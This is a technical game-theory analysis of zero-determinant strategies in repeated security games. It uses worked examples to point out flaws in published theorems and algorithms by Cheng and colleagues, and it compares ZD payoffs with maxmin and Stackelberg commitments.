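α(U_d^u(k) − U_d^c(1)) + β(U_a^u(k) − U_a^c(1)) ≤ 0.

The first term can't be negative, since neither of its factors is positive. The second therefore can't be positive, and with β above zero this means

U_a^u(k) ≤ U_a^c(1).

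An attacker that finds the guard at target 1 still has no better option than attacking target 1. The defender therefore doesn't need a line in any case where the program finds one, because the defender could post the guard at target 1 permanently and earn its highest payoff in a single round, without memory or a ZD strategy.

Game C fails the program for this reason. With the guard at target 1, the attacker would get 3 at target 2 and only 1 at target 1. Renumbering the targets doesn't help. Every two-target game that meets the 2023 conditions fails, because the attacker in those games always prefers the target without the guard. Passing the 2026 program is therefore sufficient for reaching the ceiling but not necessary, and the program excludes all the games in the first case of the 2023 theorem.

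It misses them because it considers only one of two possible sign arrangements for B, in which B is at most zero when the guard is at target 1 and at least zero when the guard is at target K. The defender can also enforce a line with these signs reversed. Reversing the inequalities on B while keeping those on α and β gives a second program, which Game C satisfies with α = −1/12, β = 1 and γ = −5/6. A defender looking for an ideal ZD strategy should check both programs and try each of the other targets as target K.

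### Equalizer, extortionate and generous versions

Cheng and colleagues derive three corollaries from the program. The first sets α = 0, which gives an equalizer that holds the attacker's payoff at U_a^c(1). This corollary requires the attacker to get at least that payoff from a covered attack on target K and from an uncovered attack on target 1, at most that payoff from an uncovered attack on target K, and exactly that payoff from an uncovered attack on any other target.

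The other two corollaries use the form u_d − θ = χ(u_a − θ) from the previous section, with χ ≥ 1 for extortionate strategies and χ ≤ 1 for generous ones. Both reverse the program's inequalities, which looks like a slip because the paper presents these corollaries as special cases. However, the reversed inequalities match those of the second program, so the extortion corollary covers Game C, with χ = 12 and θ = 10/11.

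Some smaller misprints need correcting first. All three corollaries apply the equality for the middle targets to target K as well, although the program stops at K − 1. The generous corollary defines χ as a fraction with the same attacker payoff in the numerator and denominator, which would always equal 1. The numerator should contain the defender's payoff. Finally, χ must be positive, or a best-responding attacker will move away from the defender's best outcome.

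In a security game, these names don't reliably indicate which player earns more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the baseline θ separates the two types. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) defines an extortionate strategy as one whose baseline is the payoff for mutual defection, so the extortioner earns more than its opponent unless both get that payoff. A generous strategy uses the payoff for mutual cooperation as its baseline, so the generous player earns less than its opponent unless both get that payoff. In Game C, the baseline of 10/11 is just the point where the line crosses u_d = u_a. Against an attacker that always hits target 2, the "extortionate" defender earns 0.08 and the attacker earns 0.84.

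### Who gains from being guarded

The clearest example of a player that benefits from coverage is in the 2026 paper's crowdsourcing application. A requester publishes K tasks and checks one per round, and a worker chooses which task to do. An honest worker receives the pay for its task if the requester checks and accepts it, and nothing otherwise. The requester receives the value of the task if it checks the one the worker did, and pays the cost of checking either way.

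Both players want the worker to do the task that the requester checks. The requester can check its most valuable task every time, and the worker will do that task. With three or more tasks, an ideal ZD strategy amounts to the same thing. All unchecked tasks have the same pair of payoffs, and the line has to pass through that pair. B is therefore zero whenever the requester checks the most valuable task, so once the requester checks that task, it keeps checking it.

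The paper's malicious worker is closer to an attacker than this worker, who clearly isn't one. If the requester doesn't check the malicious worker's task, that worker receives the average pay of an honest worker plus an extra benefit from diverting effort elsewhere. The malicious worker gains from a check only if the pay for a checked task exceeds that sum. In the paper's other application, to connected devices, an intruder's payoff is always higher by a fixed reward when it avoids the guard. No device can therefore support an upward-sloping or flat relation, so Theorem 3 can't provide an ideal ZD strategy there.

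Game C is an intermediate case. Its attacker would most like to hit target 2 unopposed, which would hurt the defender, so their interests conflict. But if the attacker hits target 1, it prefers to meet the guard. A group that wants a public confrontation at a well-known site might have such preferences, as might a protester who hopes to be arrested on camera, but most thieves, poachers and intruders would not.

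The defender's payoff of 2 in Game C also depends on treating a foiled attack as a benefit. The attacker hits the guarded target in every round, and the defender gains 2 each time. The attacker cannot choose to stay away in this model. This outcome is not ideal for an agency that would prefer no attacks, even though it gives the defender the highest payoff in the game.

### Equalizers and ties

At k = 0, the line is flat and the ZD strategy is an equalizer. In Game C, the defender can hold the attacker's average payoff at 1, whatever the attacker does, by guarding target 1 with probabilities 1, 0, 1/2 and 1 after the four outcomes, in the order of the table. Every attacker strategy is then a best response. The defender gets 2 if the attacker always hits target 1 and 0 if it always hits target 2. An attacker that could see the guard and always hit the unguarded target would leave the defender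 with −3.

An equalizer therefore reaches the ceiling only if the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. The tie is much broader than in the single-round game, because the attacker is indifferent among all plans for the whole repeated game rather than between two targets.

A slight upward slope removes the tie, just as a small change to the mixture usually does in a single round. In Game C, any positive slope up to 1/6 gives the attacker a reason to settle on target 1. But if the attacker gets the same payoff at that target with and without the guard, the maximum slope is zero, so the defender can enforce only a flat line and has to rely on how the attacker breaks the tie.

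The second case of the 2023 theorem also relies on an equalizer. The attacker again does at least as well at target 1 when it is covered, but the defender's highest covered payoff is at target 2. Swapping the defender's covered payoffs in Game C gives an example, in which the defender gets 1 for catching an attack on target 1 and 2 for catching one on target 2. The attacker can secure at least 0 by always attacking target 1, so the defender can't hold the attacker to the −1 it would get from being caught every time at target 2.

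Cheng and colleagues have the defender fix the attacker's payoff at the lowest value the attacker can secure in this way, here 0. The defender can then earn at most 3/2, by catching the attacker equally often at each target. The defender cannot earn more with any memory-one commitment, because the attacker never accepts less than 0.

The defender can only approach this payoff, although the theorem is stated as if it were attained. The guard has to move between the targets at random, so the attacker can't meet the guard in every round. If the defender multiplies B by −0.01 to get the guard's movements, and the attacker always goes where the guard was last, the defender averages about 1.47. This average gets closer to 3/2 if the guard moves less often.

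However, the attacker has no reason to be so helpful. If the guard is at target 2 and the attacker keeps hitting target 1, the guard never moves and the defender gets −4. A slight slope helps here too. Suppose the defender enforces u_a = (u_d + 4)/100, again multiplying B by −0.01. The attacker can earn 0.054 by following the guard, and whenever it earns at least that much on this line, the defender gets at least 1.44.

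### Equalizers with discounting

The other 2023 paper by Cheng and colleagues covers only equalizers and discounts payoffs by a factor δ per round. It proves three results for a leader and a follower with two actions each.

The first is a condition for an equalizer to exist. Both of the follower's payoffs under one of the leader's actions must exceed both of its payoffs under the other. Let g and G be the smallest and largest of these differences between actions, and let w be the largest difference between the follower's two payoffs under the same action. An equalizer exists if

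g/(1 − δ) ≥ w/δ and g/(1 − δ) ≥ G/(1 + δ).

In Game C, g = 1, G = 4 and w = 2. The first inequality requires δ ≥ 2/3 and the second δ ≥ 3/5, so the defender has an equalizer if δ is at least 2/3.

The second result gives the range of values at which the leader can fix the follower's payoff. In Game C, this range approaches the interval from 0 to 1 as δ approaches 1. The range also depends on where the defender starts. With δ = 0.9, a defender that starts at target 1 can hold the attacker's payoff at 1, but one that starts at target 2 can hold it at no more than 7/9.

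For the third result, Cheng and colleagues express the gap between the best equalizer and the SSE as the SSE payoff minus a quantity L(δ), assuming that both players start with their second action. They calculate the leader's payoff for each of the two equalizers at the ends of the range against each of the follower's 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. L(δ) is the largest of these 32 payoffs.

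This formula gives the gap but doesn't show that it is small. Taking the largest value also assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, because every follower strategy is a best response to an equalizer. A cautious leader would calculate the smallest payoff for each equalizer instead.

The paper extends these results to several followers, where the leader fixes a weighted sum of their payoffs. The formula for the gap then holds only if all followers have identical payoffs, so that fixing the sum also fixes each follower's payoff.

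In simulations with random payoffs and δ = 0.9, the equalizer sometimes earned the leader as much as the SSE against one follower, but always earned less against two. Even without discounting, the leader has an equalizer only when the follower's two highest payoffs belong to the same leader action. If the follower's four payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, this happens with probability 1/3.

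## Why linear relations fall short in standard security games

In Game C, a ZD strategy reached the ceiling because the attacker preferred to meet the guard at target 1. In a standard security game, coverage hurts the attacker at every target. Every line the defender can enforce therefore slopes downward, so an attacker that maximizes its own payoff also minimizes the defender's. Against such an attacker, a ZD strategy earns at most the maxmin value, which the defender could secure with a fixed mixed strategy and without knowing the attacker's payoffs. In Game A, a ZD strategy always earns less than the maxmin value.

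### Every enforceable line slopes downward

The defender's gain from coverage at target t is Δ_d(t) = U_d^c(t) − U_d^u(t), and the attacker's loss is Δ_a(t) = U_a^u(t) − U_a^c(t). In a standard security game, both are positive at every target. As before, B = αu_d + βu_a + γ, and B^c(t) and B^u(t) keep their earlier definitions.

Under Ueda's condition, the defender can enforce the line only if there are two different guard positions, i and j, such that B is at least zero after every attack when the guard is at i, and at most zero after every attack when the guard is at j. It is enough to consider attacks on targets i and j.

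- An attack on i meets the guard if the guard is at i and misses it if the guard is at j. So B^c(i) ≥ 0 ≥ B^u(i), and subtracting gives αΔ_d(i) ≥ βΔ_a(i).
- An attack on j meets the guard if the guard is at j and misses it if the guard is at i. So B^u(j) ≥ 0 ≥ B^c(j), and subtracting gives αΔ_d(j) ≤ βΔ_a(j).

The previous section used the first of these inequalities to rule out flat and upward-sloping lines. Together, the two inequalities also rule out vertical lines, because if β were zero, α would have to be zero too, and there would be no line. So for any number of targets, α and β have the same sign and the line slopes downward.

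The derivation also limits how steep the line can be. If α and β are positive, dividing the inequalities gives

Δ_a(i)/Δ_d(i) ≤ α/β ≤ Δ_a(j)/Δ_d(j).

The ratio Δ_a/Δ_d is the amount the attacker loses when a target is covered, divided by the amount the defender gains. In Game A it is 2/6 = 1/3 at target 1 and 4/2 = 2 at target 2, so along every enforceable line the attacker's payoff falls by between 1/3 and 2 units for each unit the defender's payoff rises. Along the line 4u_d + 3u_a = 4, it falls by 4/3 units.

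The lines that the derivation excludes include vertical lines, which would fix the defender's own payoff. In their 2023 paper on long-run averages, Cheng and colleagues write that the defender can fix its own payoff if an unguarded attack on target 2 gives it a higher payoff than a guarded one, but their first assumption rules out this condition.

### Games with the same ratio at every target

In a zero-sum game, coverage lowers the attacker's payoff by as much as it raises the defender's, so the ratio is 1 at every target. Whenever the ratio is the same at every target, the two inequalities above can hold only as equalities. B is then zero after any attack on i or j, whether or not the target is guarded. The equality for the remaining K − 2 targets makes B zero after an unguarded attack on any of them, and coverage there doesn't change it. Since B is zero at every outcome, the relation would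 hold however anyone played, and the defender enforces nothing. A zero-sum security game therefore has no ZD strategy, although its maxmin value and its ceiling are equal.

The connected-device application in Cheng and colleagues' 2026 paper has the same property. Intercepting an attack adds the same amount S to the defender's payoff at every device and takes the same reward R from the attacker, so the ratio is always R/S. For most migration and attack costs, the defender can't enforce any linear relation, and for the rest, Ru_d + Su_a is constant whatever the players do. The paper reports that its ZD strategy earned nearly as much as the SSE in this application, and sometimes the same, but with the payoffs as stated, enforcing a linear relation can't be the reason.

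### Switching between mixtures

So far the defender has switched between fixed posts. *Zero-determinant strategies in repeated continuously-relaxed games* (2025) instead treats every mixture as an action. It discusses "two-point" strategies, which use only two mixtures. A defender might hope to escape the downward slope by switching between two well-chosen mixtures.

It can't. Suppose mixture x keeps the expected value of B at or above zero against every attack, and mixture y keeps it at or below zero. If x_t and y_t are their coverage probabilities at target t, subtracting gives

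(x_t − y_t)(αΔ_d(t) − βΔ_a(t)) ≥ 0 for every t.

The defender has one guard, so both sets of probabilities add up to 1. If the mixtures differ, x covers some target more than y does and another target less. These two targets give the same pair of inequalities as i and j did, so the line slopes downward again. Avoiding a downward slope requires x and y to be the same mixture, so that B has an expected value of zero against every attack. The SSE mixture in Game A enforces the flat line u_a = 1/3 this way, but the defender there isn't reacting to anything.

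### From the slope to the maxmin value

By the minimax theorem, the attacker has a mixed strategy that holds the defender's expected payoff to at most the maxmin value v in every round, whatever the defender does. In Game A, the attacker does this by attacking target 1 with probability 1/4.

Suppose the attacker used the punishing mixture against a ZD strategy. The average payoffs would be a pair on the enforced line with u_d at most v. A best response earns the attacker at least as much as the punishing mixture does, and on a downward-sloping line, a higher payoff for the attacker means a lower one for the defender. The defender therefore gets at most v against a best response. Adding this to the earlier chain gives

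ZD payoff ≤ maxmin value ≤ single-round Stackelberg value ≤ memory-one value.

A zero-determinant (ZD) strategy can match the memory-one ceiling only if all four are equal. This also holds with discounted payoffs, because a ZD strategy still needs B to have the same signs.

On a downward-sloping line, the defender's payoff also doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks ties. All best responses give the attacker the same payoff, so the line gives the defender the same payoff too. With an equalizer, the defender's payoff does depend on how the attacker breaks ties. The defender on a downward-sloping line can predict its payoff, but that payoff is the lowest its strategy allows.

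Korzhyk and colleagues discuss unilaterally competitive games, in which a player who gains by changing its own action always makes the other player worse off. Security games lack this property, because an attacker who gives up on a heavily guarded, sensitive target and hits an undefended minor one may leave both sides better off. The SSE commitment in Game A works by making the attacker prefer target 2, where the defender loses a little, to target 1, where it would lose a lot. If the defender instead enforces a downward-sloping line, no such move exists, because anything the attacker does to raise its average payoff lowers the defender's. Enforcing the line removes the players' common interest, which helps explain why the defender loses the advantage of commitment.

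### The loss in Game A

The strategy from earlier for 4u_d + 3u_a = 4 guards target 1 with probabilities 16/17, 16/17, 1 and 3/17 after outcomes 11, 12, 21 and 22. An attacker who always hits target 2 leaves the defender with −1/2, but it can do better for itself. Its best response is to hit target 2 except when the guard has just caught it there, and then to hit target 1 once. The long-run average consists of three kinds of round:

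- In 289 rounds out of 320, the guard was at target 1 in the previous round. The attacker hits target 2, and the defender expects −15/17.
- In 17 rounds, the guard has just caught the attacker at target 2. The attacker hits target 1, and the defender expects −50/17.
- In 14 rounds, the attacker has just hit target 1 unopposed. The guard is now certain to be at target 1, so the attacker hits target 2 and the defender gets −1.

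The total is −255 − 50 − 14 = −319, so the defender averages −319/320, or about −0.997. The attacker averages 2.66. With these averages, the equations g + h_s = V(p_s) from the section on repetition show that no single departure from the plan raises the attacker's payoff, so the plan is a best response.

The defender gains almost nothing from all this. It could earn −1 by leaving the guard at target 1 forever.

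The defender does slightly better by enforcing a different line, u_d + u_a = 1. It can do this by guarding target 1 with probabilities 1, 3/4, 1 and 1/4 after outcomes 11, 12, 21 and 22. The attacker's best response is the same plan as before, and the defender averages −11/12.

| Commitment in Game A | Defender earns | Attacker earns |
|---|---|---|
| Guard always at target 1 | −1 | 3 |
| ZD strategy for 4u_d + 3u_a = 4 | −0.997 | 2.66 |
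| ZD strategy for u_d + u_a = 1 | −0.917 | 1.92 |
| Maxmin mixture, c = 5/8 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| Single-round SSE mixture, c = 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The payoffs in the table are against an attacker who best responds. The ZD strategy for 4u_d + 3u_a = 4 gives the defender 1.33 less than the SSE. It also gives the defender less, by more than half that amount, than the maxmin mixture, which needs no memory and no estimate of the attacker's payoffs.

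The defender's payoff also depends on how often the guard moves. If the defender halves every probability of moving, it still enforces the same line, 4u_d + 3u_a = 4, but earns only about −1.02, because the guard is easier to predict from its last position. As these probabilities approach zero, the defender's payoff approaches −7/6, which is what it would get against an attacker who could see the guard before choosing.

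### More than two targets

With three or more targets, ZD strategies in a standard security game can do worse still. The line has to pass through the uncovered payoffs of every target other than i and j. If the defender moves its guard only between i and j, the attacker can hit one of the other targets in every round without meeting the guard. The attacker may have a better option, but on a downward-sloping line a higher payoff for the attacker means a lower one for the defender. The defender therefore gets no more than its uncovered payoff at any target it leaves out.

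Korzhyk and colleagues use a game with three targets and one guard to show that the defender's maxmin mixture can differ from its minimax mixture. The defender gets 1, 2 or 3 for catching an attack on target 1, 2 or 3, and 0 for missing it. The attacker gets 1 for avoiding the guard and 0 otherwise. The maxmin mixture covers the three targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, while the minimax mixture covers each with probability 1/3.

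The maxmin mixture guarantees the defender a payoff of 6/11. The minimax mixture, which is also the SSE commitment, leaves the attacker indifferent among the targets, and the defender gets 3 × 1/3 = 1 from an attack on target 3.

The defender also has many ZD strategies, since the ratio Δ_a/Δ_d is 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at the three targets. But the payoff pair is (0, 1) at every uncovered target, so every enforceable line passes through that point, and B is zero whenever the attacked target is uncovered. A guard that moves between two of the targets must then stay where it is after every such attack. Once the attacker finds out where the guard is, it can attack another target in every later round and get 1, its highest payoff in the game, while the defender gets 0, its lowest. If the guard uses all three targets, this still happens, but later.

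### When a ZD strategy reaches the maxmin value

In some games a ZD strategy earns exactly the maxmin value. When there are two targets, a simple test shows whether this is possible, provided that the punishing mixture uses both targets.

A ZD strategy can earn v against a best response only if the punishing mixture is a best response. Otherwise the attacker could earn more than the punishing mixture gives it, and the defender would get less than v. A plan that mixes both targets in every round can be a best response only if the attacker is indifferent between them after every outcome that keeps recurring. Always attacking target 1 then earns the attacker the same average payoff as always attacking target 2, so under the enforced relation the defender gets v in both cases.

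Let c* be the maxmin probability of guarding target 1. Whether the attacker always hits target 1 or always hits target 2, the defender averages v only if the guard is at target 1 a fraction c* of the time. So the attacker must get the same expected payoff from both targets when the defender guards target 1 with probability c*.

Game A fails the test because, at c* = 5/8, the attacker gets −1/4 from target 1 and 3/2 from target 2. Every ZD strategy therefore gives the defender less than −1/4.

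When a game passes the test, the single-round ceiling equals the maxmin value. The attacker switches targets when the defender guards target 1 with probability exactly c*. If the defender guards target 1 less often, the attacker hits target 1, and if more often, target 2; either way, the defender gets less than v. The defender therefore gains nothing from commitment in a single round of a two-target game of this kind.

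Game B passes the test:

| Game B | Guard at the attacked target | Guard at the other target |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on target 1 | (2, −2) | (−4, 3) |
| Attack on target 2 | (1, −2) | (−1, 1) |

This is a standard security game that also meets the 2023 conditions. If the defender guards target 1 with probability c, an attack on target 1 gives the defender an expected payoff of −4 + 6c and the attacker 3 − 5c. An attack on target 2 gives the defender 1 − 2c and the attacker −2 + 3c. At c = 5/8, both attacks give the defender −1/4 and the attacker −1/8. This is both the maxmin mixture and the single-round SSE mixture.

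Guarding target 1 with probability 5/8 in every round is also a ZD strategy, unlike most fixed mixtures. Whichever target is attacked, the sum u_d + u_a is 0 when the guard is at target 1 and −1 when the guard is at target 2. For the line u_d + u_a = −3/8, B is therefore 3/8 at target 1 and −5/8 at target 2. The guard's movement is −3/8 from target 1 and 5/8 from target 2, which equals −B at every outcome.

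So a ZD strategy reaches the single-round ceiling in Game B, but only because that ceiling equals the maxmin value. A defender with unlimited memory could do better, up to a ceiling of 1/8, because the attacker can guarantee itself −1/8 and u_d + u_a is never above 0.

### The published loss formula

Theorem 2 of the 2023 paper by Cheng and colleagues gives a formula for the smallest loss a ZD strategy can have relative to the SSE. Because of the misprint described earlier, the printed formula always gives zero. This is wrong for Game A, where the ceiling is 1/3 and no ZD strategy earns more than −1/4, so the loss is at least 7/12.

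In the proof, the loss is zero only if the attacker does at least as well at target 1 with the guard there as without it. Otherwise, as in every standard security game, the loss is

U_d^SSE − U_d^u(2),

where U_d^SSE is the defender's SSE payoff and U_d^u(2) is its payoff from an unguarded attack on target 2. The proof of this second case has three steps.

1. The defender can enforce a downward-sloping line through the payoffs for an unguarded attack on target 2. The attacker's best point on this line is that attack, and the defender gets U_d^u(2).
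2. Every ZD relation slopes downward, so the attacker's best response always minimizes the defender's payoff.
3. No ZD strategy can therefore earn more than U_d^u(2).

The first two steps hold in Games A and B, but the third doesn't follow from them. The attacker's best response minimizes the defender's payoff under each ZD strategy, but that minimum differs from one strategy to another, and the proof doesn't compare the minimums.

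Game B is a counterexample to the formula. Since U_d^u(2) = −1, the formula implies that no ZD strategy can earn more than −1, but the 5/8 mixture is a ZD strategy and earns −1/4. By the maxmin bound, no ZD strategy can earn more than −1/4, so the smallest loss is U_d^SSE + 1/4, and the formula overstates it by 3/4. Game A also contradicts the formula, which again implies a limit of −1, because the ZD strategy for u_d + u_a = 1 earns −11/12.

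The third step would be correct in both games if the attacker could see the guard. On a graph of the payoffs, each enforceable line ends on the segment that joins the two unguarded outcomes, and the defender gets at most −1 on this segment. To stay at that end, the attacker has to hit the unguarded target in every round, which it can't do while the guard moves at random. On the line u_d + u_a = 1 in Game A, the end is at (−1.6, 2.6), but the attacker's best response reaches only (−0.92, 1.92).

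The formula is still useful as an upper limit on the smallest loss, because the strategy in the first step exists. The maxmin value v supplies a lower limit, so in a standard security game

U_d^SSE − v ≤ smallest loss ≤ U_d^SSE − U_d^u(2).

In Game A the limits are 7/12 and 4/3. The strategy in Cheng and colleagues' proof earns the defender −1 in this game, no more than a guard who never moves, while a fixed mixture could earn −1/4. It is therefore doubtful that the loss is tolerable, as they call it in places. They also call it "bounded", but any loss is bounded in a game with finite payoffs.

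### A program that leaves out the attacker's choice

For games in which no ZD strategy reaches the ceiling, the 2026 paper offers a program to find the best one available. Its Theorem 4 chooses the constants α, β and γ together with a pair of payoffs (u_d, u_a), and maximizes u_d subject to three conditions:

- The defender can enforce the line αu_d + βu_a + γ = 0.
- The pair is a weighted average of the game's possible outcomes.
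- The pair lies on the line.

None of these conditions requires the pair to be the one the attacker would choose. The program selects the point on the line with the highest defender payoff. The attacker would also prefer that point if the line slopes upward, but would prefer the opposite end if it slopes downward.

Cheng and colleagues address this in one sentence of their proof, citing Press and Dyson for the claim that one can construct a best response that yields exactly the chosen pair. But Press and Dyson's result is that the payoffs stay on the line whatever the opponent does, which doesn't let the enforcer pick the point.

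In Game A, the program returns 2, the defender's payoff for catching an attack on target 1. No commitment could earn this against a best-responding attacker, because the ceiling with unlimited memory is 1. Besides overstating the payoff, the error affects which strategy the defender ends up with. Every enforceable line through the point (2, −1) solves the program equally well, but the true payoffs on these lines are very different.

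| Line in Game A | Program's value | Defender earns against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| u_d + u_a = 1 | 2 | −0.92 |
| 4u_d + 3u_a = 5 | 2 | −1 |
| u_d + 3u_a = −1 | 2 | −4 |

The entry for u_d + u_a = 1 uses the strategy given above. On the line u_d + 3u_a = −1, B is zero after an unguarded attack on target 1, so the guard stays at target 2 while the attacker keeps attacking target 1. The attacker gets 1 each time, the most the line allows, and the defender gets −4, the lowest payoff in the game. A defender who trusted the program could commit to this strategy and expect to earn 2.

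As printed, the program also accepts α = β = γ = 0, like the program for ideal ZD strategies. Every payoff pair satisfies the linear equation with these coefficients, so the program can return the defender's highest payoff in any game, even one without ZD strategies. It returns 3 in the earlier two-target game where the defender can't enforce any line.

Requiring a real line and replacing the point the defender prefers with the one the attacker prefers would not repair it. The point the attacker can reach depends on the defender's whole strategy, including how fast the guard moves. For 4u_d + 3u_a = 4, the defender earns −0.997 at full speed and −1.02 at half speed, with the same α, β and γ. To find the best ZD strategy, the defender would have to compute the attacker's best response to each candidate strategy, not only to each line. The paper's Theorem 5, which states that its algorithm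 finds the best ZD strategy, has the same gap. Its proof checks that the algorithm's probabilities are valid but does not compare the resulting payoff with those of other ZD strategies.

A more modest correction would keep the program but restrict it to flat and upward-sloping lines, where a best-responding attacker has no reason to avoid the point the defender wants. The program's value would then be an upper limit on what the defender can earn with such lines. In a standard security game, however, this restriction rules out every line. A defender who wants a guarantee in such a game should compute the maxmin mixture. One who is confident that the attacker will best-respond should use the single-round SSE mixture or, if the attacker is patient and the threat credible, a strategy with longer memory.

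## What a linear relation saves in computation

In a standard security game, a ZD strategy earns the defender at most the maxmin value. A defender might accept this limit if a better strategy took too long to compute, as Cheng and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper. They estimate that computing the memory-one SSE for K targets can take time proportional to 2^(K³), while their ZD algorithm takes time proportional to K³. With ten targets, K³ is 1,000 and 2^(K³) has 302 digits.

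This comparison omits the simpler option of computing the single-round SSE mixture and playing it in every round. That takes less time than finding a ZD strategy and, in a standard game, earns at least as much. In the paper's experiment with connected devices, it usually reaches the memory-one ceiling exactly.

### The program for the memory-one ceiling

Cheng and colleagues compute the SSE with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its variables are

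- K³ probabilities for the defender, one for each previous outcome and each target it might guard next
- K³ zero-or-one variables for the attacker, which pick one target after each outcome
- the two long-run averages, V_d and V_a
- two tables of K² numbers, which measure how favourable each outcome is to each player as a starting point, like the numbers h_s in the section on repetition.

The program maximizes V_d. One set of constraints ensures that no target gives the attacker more than V_a, and a second ensures that the target the attacker picks gives exactly V_a. A third set ties V_d to the defender's payoffs under the attacker's choices. The program has 26 variables with two targets and 7,202 with fifteen.

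The program is hard to solve for two reasons. The constraints multiply the defender's probabilities by the unknown numbers in the tables, so the problem is not convex, and a solver can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The variables for the attacker's choices must also be whole numbers. The figure of 2^(K³) is the number of ways to set K³ variables to zero or one.

The count of 2^(K³) is too high, because the attacker picks exactly one target after each of K² outcomes, which leaves K^(K²) plans. With three targets there are 19,683 plans, compared with about 134 million settings of the variables. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) counts the same way for another mixed-integer program, where the structure of the attacker's choices reduces them to ordered lists of distinct targets. The number of plans in the repeated game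 still grows exponentially. Each plan also leaves a non-convex problem, and the count doesn't include the time needed to solve it.

### The three steps of the ZD algorithm

The algorithm for ZD strategies first looks for a line, then chooses a weight for each guard position, and finally computes the probabilities.

1. To find α, β and γ, it tries the program for an ideal ZD strategy. If that has no solution, it uses the program for the best available one.
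2. It gives target K a weight of zero and target K − 1 the larger of |B^c(K)| and |B^u(K)|. Each target k from 2 to K − 2 gets |B^c(k)| plus the weight of target K − 1. Target 1 gets the highest weight, which is twice the sum of the weights of targets 2 to K − 1, plus |B^c(1)| and |B^u(1)|.
3. It goes through the targets from K − 1 down to 1. For each outcome, it takes whatever part of B the earlier targets have not accounted for, subtracts a constant ω_k, divides by the target's weight, and adds 1 if the guard is already there. It replaces negative results with zero. Target K gets the remaining probability.

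Cheng and colleagues count the last step as K operations, but each operation handles a list of K² outcomes, so the step takes at least K³. The total is still K³, which seems plausible.

The third step has problems too, besides the errors in the first step's two programs described earlier, even when the line is a good one. The constants ω_k are inputs that must add to 1, and the choice of ω₁ can shift the line. For u_d + u_a = 1 in Game A, the weight of target 1 is 4. If ω₁ is 0, the algorithm gives probabilities of 1, 3/4, 1 and 1/4, the strategy from the previous section. If ω₁ is 1/2, it gives 7/8, 5/8, 7/8 and 1/8, which enforce u_d + u_a = 1/2 instead.

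With three or more targets, the algorithm may return numbers that are not probabilities. This happens in the version of Game A with a third target on the line 4u_d + 3u_a = 4 if the targets are renumbered so that the algorithm handles the extra one first. Its weight is 3, the larger of the two values of |B| at the original target 2, but |B| is 17 after an unguarded attack on target 1. With ω₁ and ω₂ set to zero, the algorithm sends the guard to the extra target with a "probability" of 17/3. The algorithm corrects negative numbers but not numbers above 1. The optimality proof relies on choosing suitable constants, but the algorithm includes no method for finding them.

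### The experiment with connected devices

The main test of the algorithm is its application to connected devices, which uses the interception gain S and the attacker's reward R from the previous section. Y_k is the average cost of moving the protection service to device k, and C_k is the cost of attacking that device.

| Attack on device k | Protected | Unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | S − Y_k | −Y_k |
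| Attacker | −C_k | R − C_k |

Cheng and colleagues varied the migration costs with a parameter between 0 and 1 and used three different sets of attack costs. The ZD strategy earned as much as the SSE, or nearly as much. They also timed both methods on 50 random games of each size. Computing the SSE took substantially longer for 2 to 15 targets, and its running time grew much faster in a second test with more targets. The text gives no values for S, R or the costs, and no running times in seconds.

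The previous section showed that an exact linear relation can't explain the small gap. For an attack on device k, protected or not,

Ru_d + Su_a = RS − M_k, where M_k = RY_k + SC_k.

If the M_k differ, the defender has no ZD strategy.

The algorithm therefore can't produce a strategy for this game. In the program for an ideal ZD strategy, the conditions on devices 1 and K require αS ≤ βR and αS ≥ βR, so αS = βR. Since α can't be positive and β can't be negative, both must be zero, and so must γ. Every weight in the second step is then zero, and the third step divides by zero. A numerical solver might return tiny nonzero values instead, but the algorithm would then divide by rounding errors and replace negative results with zero.

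The timing test has a similar problem. If the random games used the device payoffs, none of them had a ZD strategy. If all the payoffs were independent random numbers, games with five or more targets almost never had one. So for most sizes, the test measured how quickly the algorithm returned something other than a ZD strategy.

### The exact optimum in the device game

The SSE that the mixed-integer program finds so slowly has a simple formula in the device game. Let C be the average attack cost. The attacker is indifferent among all the devices if the defender protects device k with probability

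c_k = 1/K + (C − C_k)/R.

These probabilities add up to 1, and none is negative as long as no attack cost exceeds the average by more than R/K. The attacker then gets v = R − R/K − C at every device. Ties go to the defender, so the attack falls on the device with the lowest M_k, and the defender earns

(RS − M_min − Sv)/R.

No commitment can earn the defender more than the amount above, even with unlimited memory. An attacker that picks a device uniformly at random in every round gets v on average wherever the protection is, so an attacker that best responds gets at least v. Since Ru_d + Su_a is never above RS − M_min, an attacker payoff of at least v limits the defender to that amount. The ceiling is the same for single-round, memory-one and unlimited-memory commitments.

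For example, suppose three devices have R = 6 and S = 3, attack costs of 1, 2 and 3, and average migration costs of 1, 1 and 2. The M_k are 9, 12 and 21, so there is no ZD strategy. The defender protects the devices with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the attacker gets 2, and the defender earns (18 − 9 − 6)/6 = 1/2. Computing these values takes a few lines of arithmetic, while the mixed-integer program has 74 variables.

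The formula may also explain the small gap in the experiment. When both the SSE and the maxmin mixture protect every device some of the time, their payoffs differ by the gap between the average and lowest M_k, divided by R. In the example, this is (14 − 9)/6 = 5/6. If the M_k in the experiment were close together, the game was nearly zero-sum, and an ordinary maxmin mixture would also have come close to the SSE.

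### Whether the memory-one ceiling is hard to compute

The estimate of 2^(K³) is an upper limit on the time one method needs, so it doesn't rule out a faster one. But Cheng and colleagues argue that the difficulty is inherent in the problem, for two reasons.

Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, but easy problems can also be written as mixed-integer programs. For example, Kiekintveld and colleagues' ERASER algorithm uses one to find the single-round SSE, although their ORIGAMI algorithm solves the same problem in time proportional to K² when the game is standard.

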